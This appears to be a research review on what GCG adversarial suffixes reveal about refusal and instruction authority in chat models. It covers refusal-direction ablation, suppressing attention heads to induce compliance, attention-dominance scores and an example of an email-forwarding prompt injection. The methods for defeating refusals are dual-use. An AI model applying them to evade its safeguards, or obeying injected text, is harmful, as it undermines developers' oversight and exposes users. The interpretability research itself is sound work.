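# What adversarial suffixes reveal about how language models represent instruction authority

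## Instruction authority, chat formats and optimized strings

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually unreadable, that a search procedure has optimized to make such a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. When a user pastes the string after the request, the model often complies. A human reader can find no argument for the request in the string, nor any claim of permission.

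These strings interest researchers who study how models work internally because they raise a question about instruction authority, meaning how much weight a model gives an instruction because of who issued it. Developers intend their models to obey some sources over others. If gibberish can undo a refusal, then either the model treats it as coming from a source with more authority than its real one, or the gibberish works in a way that doesn't involve authority. Telling these apart requires knowing how text reaches a model, how developers intended it to rank sources, and what the search that produced the string was designed to optimize.

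### One stream of text, several speakers

Before a model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it writes by repeating that step. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, its own earlier replies and the contents of a web page as a single continuous sequence.

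The chat template divides the sequence with special tokens that mark where each role's text begins and ends. A role is the labeled source of a stretch of text. System text sets general instructions and limits, user text comes from the person in the conversation, and assistant text is the model's reply. Models that reason at length before answering have a separate role for that reasoning, and models that call other programs have a tool role for what those programs return, such as search results.

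The application attaches these labels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines a message format in which the model never generates a message's role, and a developer may submit assistant messages that the model did not write. The user role is also a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model. A label is therefore the application's statement about where text came from, and the model receives it as a few extra tokens. The model has to learn in training what those tokens mean and how much weight to give them.

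### The intended order of priority

The instruction hierarchy is the order that model developers intend among roles. OpenAI publishes its version in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganization around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The section on that value contains OpenAI's hierarchy, which it calls the "chain of command". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

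In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and finds the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He also notes that the document remains the only source of rules at the highest level. The 2025 wording is therefore still a fair guide to the details. In that version, OpenAI ranks root rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, then guidelines, which are weak defaults that context alone can override. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any message have no authority.

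To apply this ranking, the model is supposed to gather every instruction that might be relevant and give each the authority of the message or Spec section that contains it. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with the letter or intent of a higher one, drop any that a later message at the same level has replaced, and follow the rest.

In this scheme, a text's authority does not always match its role label. A paragraph that a user quotes has no authority even though it is in the user's message, and a tool's output can gain some if the user asks the model to follow the instructions in it. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, not from any message in the conversation, so the model has to learn them in training.

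OpenAI's Model Spec describes what authority a piece of text should have, but researchers can't learn from it what the network computes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation." OpenAI deliberately leaves out token formats and training recipes because they may change while the desired behavior stays the same. The company also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

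### Training a model to rank its sources

OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to train a hierarchy of instructions into a model. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, they argued that many attacks succeed because models give system prompts the same priority as text from users and third parties. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits their work as the first to address the problem through training.

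Their method depends on whether a lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If a developer has set up a bot to sell cars and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the two instructions are compatible and the bot should comply. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if there is no other way to proceed. For compatible instructions, the researchers split composite requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text. They treated anything resembling an instruction in a web search result as conflicting.

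This method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defense against system prompt extraction by 63%. It also raised robustness to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. However, it made the model ignore or refuse some harmless queries.

The jailbreak result could mean that ranking sources and refusing harmful requests depend on something shared inside the model, so that training one strengthens the other. It could also mean that the training made the model warier in general, which fits the over-refusals at least as well. We can't tell from the training targets which explanation is right, because they specify only what the model should write. A model could meet them with an internal representation of which sources take priority, or with many learned reactions to text that looks like an attack.

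Later work has added levels. The 2026 paper on gravity-weighted optimization trains a five-level hierarchy on pairs of better and worse answers, and demands a wider gap between the two answers the further apart the conflicting levels lie. OpenAI's own terms have shifted as well, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers:

| Source of the text | Wallace and colleagues | OpenAI, 2025 wording |
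|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules of the Model Spec | no separate level | root |
| The model's provider, in a message | no separate level | system |
| The application's developer | system message, highest privilege | developer |
| The end user | medium privilege | user |
| The model's earlier output | lower privilege | no authority |
| Tool output, such as a web page | lowest privilege | no authority |

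Experiments on openly released models generally keep the older sense of "system", in which whoever deploys the model writes the system prompt.

### What an adversarial suffix is optimized for

Most of the suffixes that researchers have studied come from one method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Write q for the request, x for the suffix and y for an agreeable opening to the reply, along the lines of "Sure, here is". In the notation of Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the suffix is the solution to

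min over x of −log p(y | q, x)

where p(y | q, x) is the probability that the model begins its reply with y when it has read q followed by x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens of y, each given everything before it. The negative logarithm turns high probability into low loss: with natural logarithms, an opening that the model would produce once in a thousand times has a loss of about 6.9, and one that it would produce half the time has a loss of about 0.7. GCG searches for x with gradients, which estimate how the loss would change if the tokens of the suffix were different.

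Zou and colleagues optimize the suffix to produce an agreeable opening and leave the rest of the answer unspecified. They explain that a particular harmful answer would be a poor target because many different answers would do and because it would tie the suffix to a single request. Their intuition was that if the agreeable opening is a model's most likely reply, the model will probably go on to comply. This does not always happen. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) has a separate category for attacks in which the model opens agreeably and then declines.

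The formula contains no term for authority or roles. The request and suffix both sit in the user's turn, under the same label, so the developers' rules give them the same authority. Imitating a system message helps the search only if it makes y more likely. If suffixes do turn out to alter the authority that a model assigns to text, the search will have produced that effect without being designed to, because it makes an agreeable opening more likely.

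Some suffixes also work on requests and models they were not optimized for. Strings that Zou and colleagues built on open models succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, commercial models whose internals they could not see, but only 2.1% of the time on Claude. All of these models are now more than three years old. A string that works on many unrelated requests presumably acts on something those requests have in common inside the model, which is a good part of why interpretability researchers study suffixes.

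### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to comply with a request that it would otherwise refuse because of its content. In a prompt injection, the model obeys text from a low-authority source as though it were an instruction. For example, an email assistant might forward the whole inbox because a message it read told it to. This would have been proper if the inbox's owner had asked for it, but the message's sender had no authority to do so.

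Papers differ on what counts as an injection. Wallace and colleagues also speak of a "direct" injection when end users themselves type instructions meant to subvert the developer's design. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if the user's message impersonates a role with more privilege, for instance by imitating a system prompt, and they note that jailbreaking is broader than that. A GCG suffix doesn't obviously impersonate anyone, so on either usage it belongs with the jailbreaks until someone shows otherwise. Mowshowitz reports that the new list of risks in the October 2026 Model Spec similarly separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers.

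Read literally, the Spec makes a jailbreak a breach of authority too, because the rule against helping to build a bomb is a root rule and outranks the user. But that rule doesn't appear in the conversation. A model that refuses may be deferring to a higher-ranked instruction, in some sense detectable in its activations, or it may simply have learned to refuse requests with certain content. In the second case, a suffix could eliminate refusal without changing how the model ranks system, user and tool text. Much of the later evidence bears on which explanation is right.

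### Looking inside the model

Chat models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens through a series of layers. Each layer takes one vector (a long list of numbers) for every token position and computes an update to it. Researchers call these vectors activations.

The residual stream is a vector at each token position that every layer adds to. Ben-Tov and colleagues write the vector after a layer as the sum of the previous layer's vector, the output of a small network that works on that position alone, and the output of the attention sublayer. Only attention brings in information from earlier positions.

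Attention heads work in parallel to move information between token positions. At each position, a head gives that position and every earlier one a score between 0 and 1. It then adds a transformed copy of the vector at each of them, scaled by the score, to the current position's vector. Because these contributions are summed, researchers can calculate how much of the total came from the request and how much from the suffix. They usually do this at the end of the prompt, where a few chat template tokens follow the suffix and open the assistant's turn, because the model computes the first token of its reply at the last of these tokens.

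A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is in French, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form, but the model may not use it.

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behavior changes. Researchers often obtain the vector by comparing the activations on two sets of prompts. The most important example for suffixes is the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the residual stream stops refusals, and adding it causes them.

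Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which of them cause an outcome. A researcher can take a failed attack and a successful attack on the same request, copy the activations at a chosen position from the successful run into the failed one, and check whether the attack then succeeds. This gives stronger evidence about causes than a probe can, but the evidence holds only for the kinds of prompts tested.

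### Permission, influence and the speaker

Studies of suffixes and injections measure different things, and their results are easy to confuse. Some results, including measurements along the refusal direction, concern whether the model treats a request as one to answer or one to refuse. These measurements provide little evidence about how the model represents the source of a request, since a harmful request can come from anyone.

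Others measure how strongly a stretch of text influences the output. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score, the share of an attention layer's output at one position that comes from a given stretch of text. Text can have a strong influence without having authority. When a user asks for a translation of a letter, the letter shapes nearly every word of the reply, but that doesn't mean the model treats the letter as an instruction.

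A third question is which role the model attributes text to. Ye and colleagues study this with role probes, classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's activations. Any combination of answers to the three questions is possible. For example, a suffix might dominate the attention output while the activations still correctly represent it as user text, and an injected command might be represented as the user's words without dominating the attention output.

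Even when a model correctly identifies who gave an instruction, it still has to apply the hierarchy of roles. Ye and colleagues make this point about earlier experiments in which moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged. The models may have misidentified the source, or they may have identified it correctly but failed to apply the hierarchy, and the output would look the same in either case.

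## What happens to the refusal signal when a suffix is added

To study how a suffix affects refusal, researchers need to measure refusal inside the model. Most later work starts from the measure in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. That paper also includes an early experiment on how a suffix changes the measurement, with only one suffix and one small model.

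### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues collected harmful and harmless requests, using 128 of each to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among them. They ran a model on the requests and recorded the residual stream at the chat template tokens that follow the request. For a given layer and token position, let μ be the average activation over the harmful requests and ν the average over the harmless ones. The candidate direction is the difference between them:

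r = μ − ν

Averaging smooths out features of individual requests, such as their topics, and subtracting one average from the other removes what the two sets share. The result is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, which also reflects any other systematic difference between the sets, such as writing style.

This gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. The researchers kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behavior as little as possible. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes the vector's effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might represent something like harm or danger.

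To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, written r̂, and replaced each activation x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x is the projection of x onto the direction, or how far x extends along it. They made this replacement at every layer and token position so no later layer could bring the direction back. To add the direction, they added r to the activations at the layer r came from.

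The experiments covered 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

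Models with the direction removed scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. Only their scores on TruthfulQA dropped consistently. That test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

### What a projection leaves out

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but an example with two is enough to show what the measure can miss. Take the unit direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the activation (3, −1) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. If the first came from a harmful request and the second from the same request with a suffix, the refusal signal would have fallen by four fifths.

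Removing the refusal component from (3, −1) leaves (2.4, −1.8), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction and has length 3. The projection onto the refusal direction doesn't measure this remainder, which could represent the topic of the request, the harm in it, or the fact that a user wrote it. All of this information could remain even if the refusal signal collapses.

Some studies report the cosine instead, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation. The cosine is 1 for (3, 4) and about 0.32 for (3, −1). But the cosine can also fall when the refusal component stays the same and other components grow. The activation (12.6, −3.2) has a projection of 5, the same as (3, 4), but its length is 13, so its cosine is only about 0.38.

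### One suffix on one small model

For the suffix experiment, Arditi and colleagues used Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models, and a single adversarial suffix that worked on it. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, freshly drawn for each request. The random suffixes controlled for the effect of adding any gibberish. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

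"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" measures the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt. The similarity was very high for harmful requests and remained high when a random suffix was added. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

To find the source of the drop, the researchers measured each attention head's direct contribution to the refusal direction by projecting the head's output onto it. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these heads' contributions, but random suffixes did not. It is therefore unlikely that the cosine fell only because the activation had grown in other directions.

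The eight heads normally attend mostly to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention moved from the request to the suffix. A natural explanation is that these heads turn harmful content in the request into a refusal signal, so they write less of that signal when they draw on the suffix instead. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers didn't restore the heads' attention to the request to see whether refusal came back. Ben-Tov and colleagues separately measure how strongly suffixes capture attention, using a dominance score.

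Arditi and colleagues present this result as preliminary. A different suffix, or the same kind of suffix on a larger model, might have worked through a different mechanism. They also note an apparent conflict with *Representation Engineering* (2023), in which Zou, Phan and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes did not much change a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

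### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, to find out why a suffix optimized for one request often works on others. For each of four models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried the suffixes on the other requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but succeeded on others.

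Ball and colleagues measured how far the activation for the request alone extends along the refusal direction, how much the suffix reduces that projection (the "suffix push"), and how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the direction (the "orthogonal shift"). If a suffix moved the activation in the two-number example from (3, 4) to (3, −1), the projection would fall from 5 to 1, so the push would be 4, and the orthogonal shift would be 3.

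On all four models, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the cosine with the refusal direction, while the three least successful barely changed it. For each language model, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to 990,000 suffix-request pairs. The table shows the coefficients as odds ratios. A value of 21 means that raising the measure by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a successful jailbreak by 21 when the other measures are at their averages.

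| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 21 | 32 | 37 | 2.9 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Request's own refusal signal | 0.28 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Share of variation explained by the measures | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

A larger push made success more likely on every model. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, making success more likely on Qwen and Llama 3.2 and less likely on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained at most 5% of the variation. This suggests that a widely effective suffix acts on something that has little to do with a request's topic.

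GCG optimizes suffixes only to make the model begin its response agreeably, but the suffixes it produced often moved activations away from refusal. Those that moved activations furthest tended to transfer best.

The evidence is weaker for transfer from one model to another. Suffixes taken from Llama 3.2 to Qwen showed much the same pattern as within Qwen. In the other direction, none of the measures had a significant effect, probably because so few attacks succeeded. Most of this evidence is also correlational. In a more direct test, the researchers reworded requests and found that versions with a stronger refusal signal were slightly harder to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

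### Heads that keep signaling harm

The total refusal signal can drop while some of the components contributing to it stay active. Arditi and colleagues examined only the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (June 2026), Yin, Han and Li surveyed several hundred heads in Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B. They traced the refusal direction backward through the layers to estimate each head's contribution, then compared these estimates across harmless requests, refused harmful requests, and successful attacks on those same harmful requests.

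The attacks included GCG suffixes, readable jailbreaks, and very long prompts filled with examples. From about 10,000 attempts, the researchers kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the attacked version. That left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

In Llama 3, 80 heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests and behaved much the same under attack. Another 21 contributed less to the refusal signal under attack, and 17 contributed more. The corresponding numbers for Llama 2 were 43, 20 and 19. Most of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, and most of the strengthened ones were in the middle layers.

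To test whether the weakened heads matter, Yin and colleagues suppressed them while the models processed ordinary harmful requests. Suppressing eight heads made Llama 3 comply 95.0% of the time and Llama 2 81.6%. When about 20 randomly chosen heads were suppressed instead, the models complied only 4.0% and 10.2% of the time. A jailbreak therefore needs to disable only a small part of the model, although the researchers don't claim that real attacks work only this way.

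It is harder to judge how much of the harm signal survives. In the middle layers, the average size of the heads' contributions under a successful attack was 72% of its normal level for harmful requests in Llama 3 and 56% in Llama 2. But this average ignores sign, so a head that strongly opposes refusal counts as much as one that strongly promotes it. When Yin and colleagues suppressed the strengthened heads, the average fell by a further 14% in Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 2, so most of the surviving activity comes from other components.

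The strengthened heads may not show that a model still recognizes the harm in the original request. Yin and colleagues divided each head's contribution between the words of the request and the text that the attack added. The weakened and strengthened heads responded similarly to the request, but the added text lowered the output of the weakened heads and raised that of the strengthened ones. The strengthened heads may therefore be reacting to something suspicious in the attack itself. The 80 and 43 heads that stayed stable are better evidence that the model still registers the harmful request.

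A smaller check on Llama 3 70B found the same arrangement, with weakened heads in early layers and strengthened ones in the middle. Reaching a similar compliance rate required suppressing about 40 heads rather than eight. The heads were classified using only 40 successful attacks, and none of this work covers the network outside attention. Because the published results combine several kinds of attack, they also don't show how much of the pattern holds for suffixes alone.

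### Harm and refusal as separate features

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, its representation of harm should be separable from the mechanism that determines whether it complies. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name.

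Yeo and colleagues looked for features that influenced refusal in each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers treated these as refusal features and the more specialized ones as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced activity in the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for a much larger random set. So harm features help to drive refusal features. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) likewise treats recognizing harm as a step before refusal.

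Yeo and colleagues then examined jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request by rewording it. They compared successful ones with blunt versions of the same requests, which the models refused. In Llama, the disguise reduced refusal features by 40% but harm features by only 10%. Much of the information about harm remained, but it no longer led to refusal. In Gemma, refusal features fell by 73% and harm features by 49%.

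Their suffix results need more caution because GCG didn't work on either model. They instead used readable suffixes that gave the request an innocent framing, and these reduced refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. A model could be responding to the meaning of such a suffix, which is much less likely with gibberish. The results show that a suffix can suppress refusal features, but not that optimized strings do it in the same way. *HARC* (2026) also finds that harm and refusal are separable and that different attacks suppress them in different combinations.

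### Which other concepts move

A suffix might move an activation along many directions besides the refusal direction. In October 2026, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues measured 1,036 directions at once in *From Stories to Features*. Each direction contrasts a concept with its opposite, such as honesty with deception. To find each direction, they had language models write 1,000 stories for each side and took the difference between the two sides' average activations, much as Arditi and colleagues had done with requests.

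They generated suffixes with a faster version of GCG for 620 harmful requests on each of Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They then compared the average activation with and without the suffixes at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The largest shifts were mostly toward compliance and away from safety. On Qwen, for example, one shift was from refusing help with biological weapons toward providing it, and another was from rejecting harmful requests written in cipher toward fulfilling them.

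The labels shouldn't be taken literally. Most of the requests had nothing to do with ciphers, and on Llama one of the largest shifts was from "inclusive design" toward "exclusive design". Related concepts have similar directions, so a general shift toward compliance would change the readings for dozens of them. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large reading may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

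The size of the shifts also doesn't closely match how often the suffixes work. On one of the two sets of requests, the suffixes raised the share of harmful answers to 56.9% on Qwen, 38.1% on Llama and only 9.8% on Gemma, yet the largest shifts on Gemma were about the same size as those on Llama. Cosines from different models aren't strictly comparable, but it seems that activations can move a long way in this direction without the model complying. The researchers compared each request only with and without its optimized suffix, so some of the movement may come from adding gibberish of any kind. Some of these directions do affect compliance, though, since steering along them changed how often two of the models complied.

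The list of concepts includes a class of 12 called "Principal Hierarchy & Trust Dynamics", which is close to instruction authority. But none of the shifts in the published top-ten lists contrasts one source of instructions with another. The closest is a shift on Gemma from treating hard constraints as non-negotiable toward treating all guidelines as equally flexible. This could mean that the model gives less weight to higher-ranked rules, or it could be one more direction that correlates with compliance.

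### Why a weaker refusal signal is not a change in authority

Refusal in these models looks like a fairly narrow step that comes after the recognition of harm. Effective suffixes reduce the signal for that step, and at least some jailbreaks leave much of the information about harm in place. The evidence for the reduced signal is now good, at least for GCG suffixes on models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the evidence that the information about harm survives comes mostly from other attacks or from mixtures of attacks.

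Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. All the requests were in the user's turn, so whatever the model represents about the user role was present in both averages and largely cancelled out. The direction therefore reflects a difference in what users ask for, with the source held fixed, and the results above don't show how the model represents who is giving an instruction.

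A low refusal signal does not show that the model represents the user as having more authority. The harmless requests had a signal about as low as harmful requests with the adversarial suffix, because they gave the model no reason to refuse. A user who asks for a recipe has no more authority than one who asks for a bomb. A suffix might lower the signal because the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it still does but this no longer leads to refusal. The suffix might also lead the model to represent the request as coming from someone entitled to make it. Only this last possibility involves authority, and the refusal signal would look the same in all three cases.

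Arditi and colleagues found one hint that system instructions can affect compliance without acting through the refusal direction. They altered models so that no layer could write to that direction, then tested them on harmful requests with and without each model's default system prompt. Llama 2 7B complied 79.9% of the time without the prompt but only 22.6% with it. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

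Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further analysis suggested the wording alone did not explain the gap. The two families may differ in how they respond to system instructions. In Llama 2, at least, the system prompt could still prevent harmful answers after the researchers removed the refusal direction. They didn't add a suffix in this test, so we don't know whether one would also have overcome the system prompt.

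## How suffixes dominate attention

A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Because a suffix comes after the request, the activations at the request's tokens are the same with or without it. A suffix that lowers the refusal signal at the end of the prompt must therefore change what information reaches later positions, and only attention carries information from one position to another.

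Ben-Tov and colleagues first looked for the path that successful attacks depend on, then measured how much the suffix contributes along it. They call the effect "hijacking", but they measured the suffix's share of an attention layer's output.

### Suffixes that work on many requests

The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google. They ran GCG 300 times, collected 1,200 suffixes, and tried each one on 741 harmful requests, about 900,000 prompts in total. This let them compare strong and weak suffixes on the same requests. They checked their main results on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

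The universality of a suffix is the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes a suffix, the best of 50 found on Llama 2, that worked on 92% of harmful requests. Such high universality is puzzling because GCG often optimizes a suffix for a single request, without rewarding success on others.

Most suffixes are far less effective. In one experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized each suffix for a single request and found an average universality of 35.1% on Qwen 2.5, 11.2% on Gemma 2 and 2.1% on Llama 3.1. An explanation of how suffixes work should also account for this variation.

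### Blocking the path from the suffix

Attention knockout tests whether a model's behavior depends on later positions attending to a given stretch of text. A researcher blocks that attention while the model runs. If the behavior changes, the blocked connection contributed to it.

A suffix can influence the reply in two main ways. The reply can draw on the suffix directly, as it can on any earlier text, or it can draw on the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, which can carry information from the suffix. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the path from the suffix to the final template tokens, nearly every attack failed. Blocking other paths had much less effect.

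Part of this result follows from how transformers work. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last template token, so if none of the final template tokens can attend to the suffix, its content can't affect that prediction. The reply should then begin roughly as it would for the request alone, usually with a refusal.

Later reply tokens could still draw on the suffix directly, but the attack still failed. Attacks also depended much less on that direct path, so the suffix seems to have most of its effect before the model has written anything. Other researchers have separately studied whether an agreeable opening is then enough to keep the model complying, by writing the start of the reply themselves.

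In the refusal studies, Arditi, Ball and their colleagues measured activations at the end of the prompt. The knockout result also supports this choice, because the suffix has to act there for the attack to work.

### Copying activations from a successful attack

Knockout shows that attacks need this path, but they might need other things too. Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the activations at the final template tokens were enough for an attack to succeed. They used 300 pairs of attacks, each with the same request but two suffixes, one that worked and one that failed. In each pair, they copied those activations from the successful attack into the failed one.

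Copying these activations usually made the failed attack succeed, even though the successful suffix was not in the prompt. It did not always work, so some attacks probably also depend on information at other positions.

The copied activations were sufficient only in a narrow sense. They switched the model from refusing to complying, but they may not have supplied everything it needed to comply, because the failed prompt still contained the harmful request and the model could draw on it while writing the answer.

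The test also doesn't identify which part of the copied activations made the difference. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of attacks that write the start of the model's reply, shows how misleading patching can be. Replacing the entire residual stream at one position restored refusal in every case, but so did patching in an average activation from harmless requests. The researchers concluded that the patch had simply disrupted the attack, so the restored refusals were not good evidence that the new activations carried information about harm.

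Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the outcome in the opposite direction, from refusal to compliance, so simple disruption is a less obvious explanation. A similar control using activations from a harmless request would still help. If those activations also made the failed attack succeed, the template tokens might only need to lack a refusal signal. Otherwise, the successful suffix would have to be supplying something more specific.

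### The dominance score

To measure the suffix's influence on the final template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the output of each attention layer into contributions from different stretches of text. For a stretch of text S, such as the suffix, the contribution at one position is

c_S = sum over heads h and tokens i in S of A(h, i) v(h, i)

where A(h, i) is the attention score that head h gives token i, and v(h, i) is that head's transformed copy of the token's vector. Adding up the contributions from all stretches of text gives the layer's total output, c. The dominance score of S is

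D_S = (c_S · c) / (c · c)

The numerator is large when the contribution is long and points in the same direction as the total. Dividing by the squared length of the total expresses the contribution as a share of the total.

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.5, −0.5), and the rest of the prompt (0.5, 0.5). They add up to (4, 1), whose squared length is 16 + 1 = 17.

| Source | Contribution | Dot product with the total | Dominance score |
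|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 13 | 0.76 |
| Request | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| Everything else | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | (4, 1) | 17 | 1 |

The scores always add up to 1, but individual scores can be negative or greater than 1. If the suffix contributed (5, 1), the request contributed (−1, 0), and the rest of the prompt contributed nothing, the total would still be (4, 1). The suffix would score 1.24 and the request −0.24, because the request's contribution points against the total.

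A high attention score doesn't guarantee high dominance. A token with an attention score of 0.9 and a transformed vector of (0.1, 0) contributes only (0.09, 0). A token with an attention score of 0.1 and a transformed vector of (4, 2) contributes (0.4, 0.2), which is about five times as long.

### GCG compared with other suffixes

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of suffix, because the last part of a prompt might dominate the final template tokens just by being closest to them. The GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of the others, though hand-written jailbreaks also scored fairly high. GCG suffixes still stood out when the researchers compared them with harmless instructions whose endings happened to be dominant.

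In successful GCG attacks, the suffix scored very high and the request very low. The suffix also outweighed the rest of the prompt, including the template tokens and the token that marks the beginning of the text. Scores varied widely among failed attacks, so the researchers next asked whether this variation related to universality.

### Dominance and universality

Ben-Tov and colleagues selected 30 harmful requests and 350 suffixes whose universality varied widely. They averaged each suffix's dominance score over the requests at each layer. They then compared these averages with the suffixes' universality, which they had calculated on a larger set of requests.

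They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if ranking the suffixes by dominance and by universality gives the same order, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. There was no correlation in the first and last layers. It was strongest in layers 18 to 21 and reached 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The researchers calculated this figure using 10 of the requests and got similar values with the other 20. On Qwen 2.5, the correlation was 0.62 at layer 21.

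The pattern held even when they measured dominance on a single randomly chosen request, which suggests that dominance depends largely on the suffix and less on how well the suffix suits a particular request. This fits Ball and colleagues' finding that similarity in meaning between requests does little to predict whether a suffix will transfer.

More universal suffixes still had higher dominance when Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the analysis using only attacks that the model had refused. They excluded successful attacks because these tend to have high dominance and universal suffixes succeed more often, which could have created the pattern. A suffix can evidently have a strong effect on attention and still fail to stop the model from refusing a particular request.

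### What a correlation of 0.55 leaves unexplained

A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance accounts for roughly 30% (0.55²) of the variation in the universality ranking. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the more dominant of two randomly chosen suffixes would also be the more universal about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The most universal suffixes in the sample all had exceptionally high dominance. High dominance may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a suffix to be widely effective. A suffix could contribute most of the attention output and still leave the refusal signal intact.

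Ball and colleagues' results suggest that two other factors affect whether a suffix succeeds. The first is how far the suffix pushes activations away from refusal. The dominance score doesn't measure the direction of that push, only how much of the output comes from the suffix. The second is the strength of the request's own refusal signal, which varies independently of the suffix. Ball and colleagues predicted the success of individual suffix-request pairs, so their figures for explained variation aren't comparable with the 30% for dominance.

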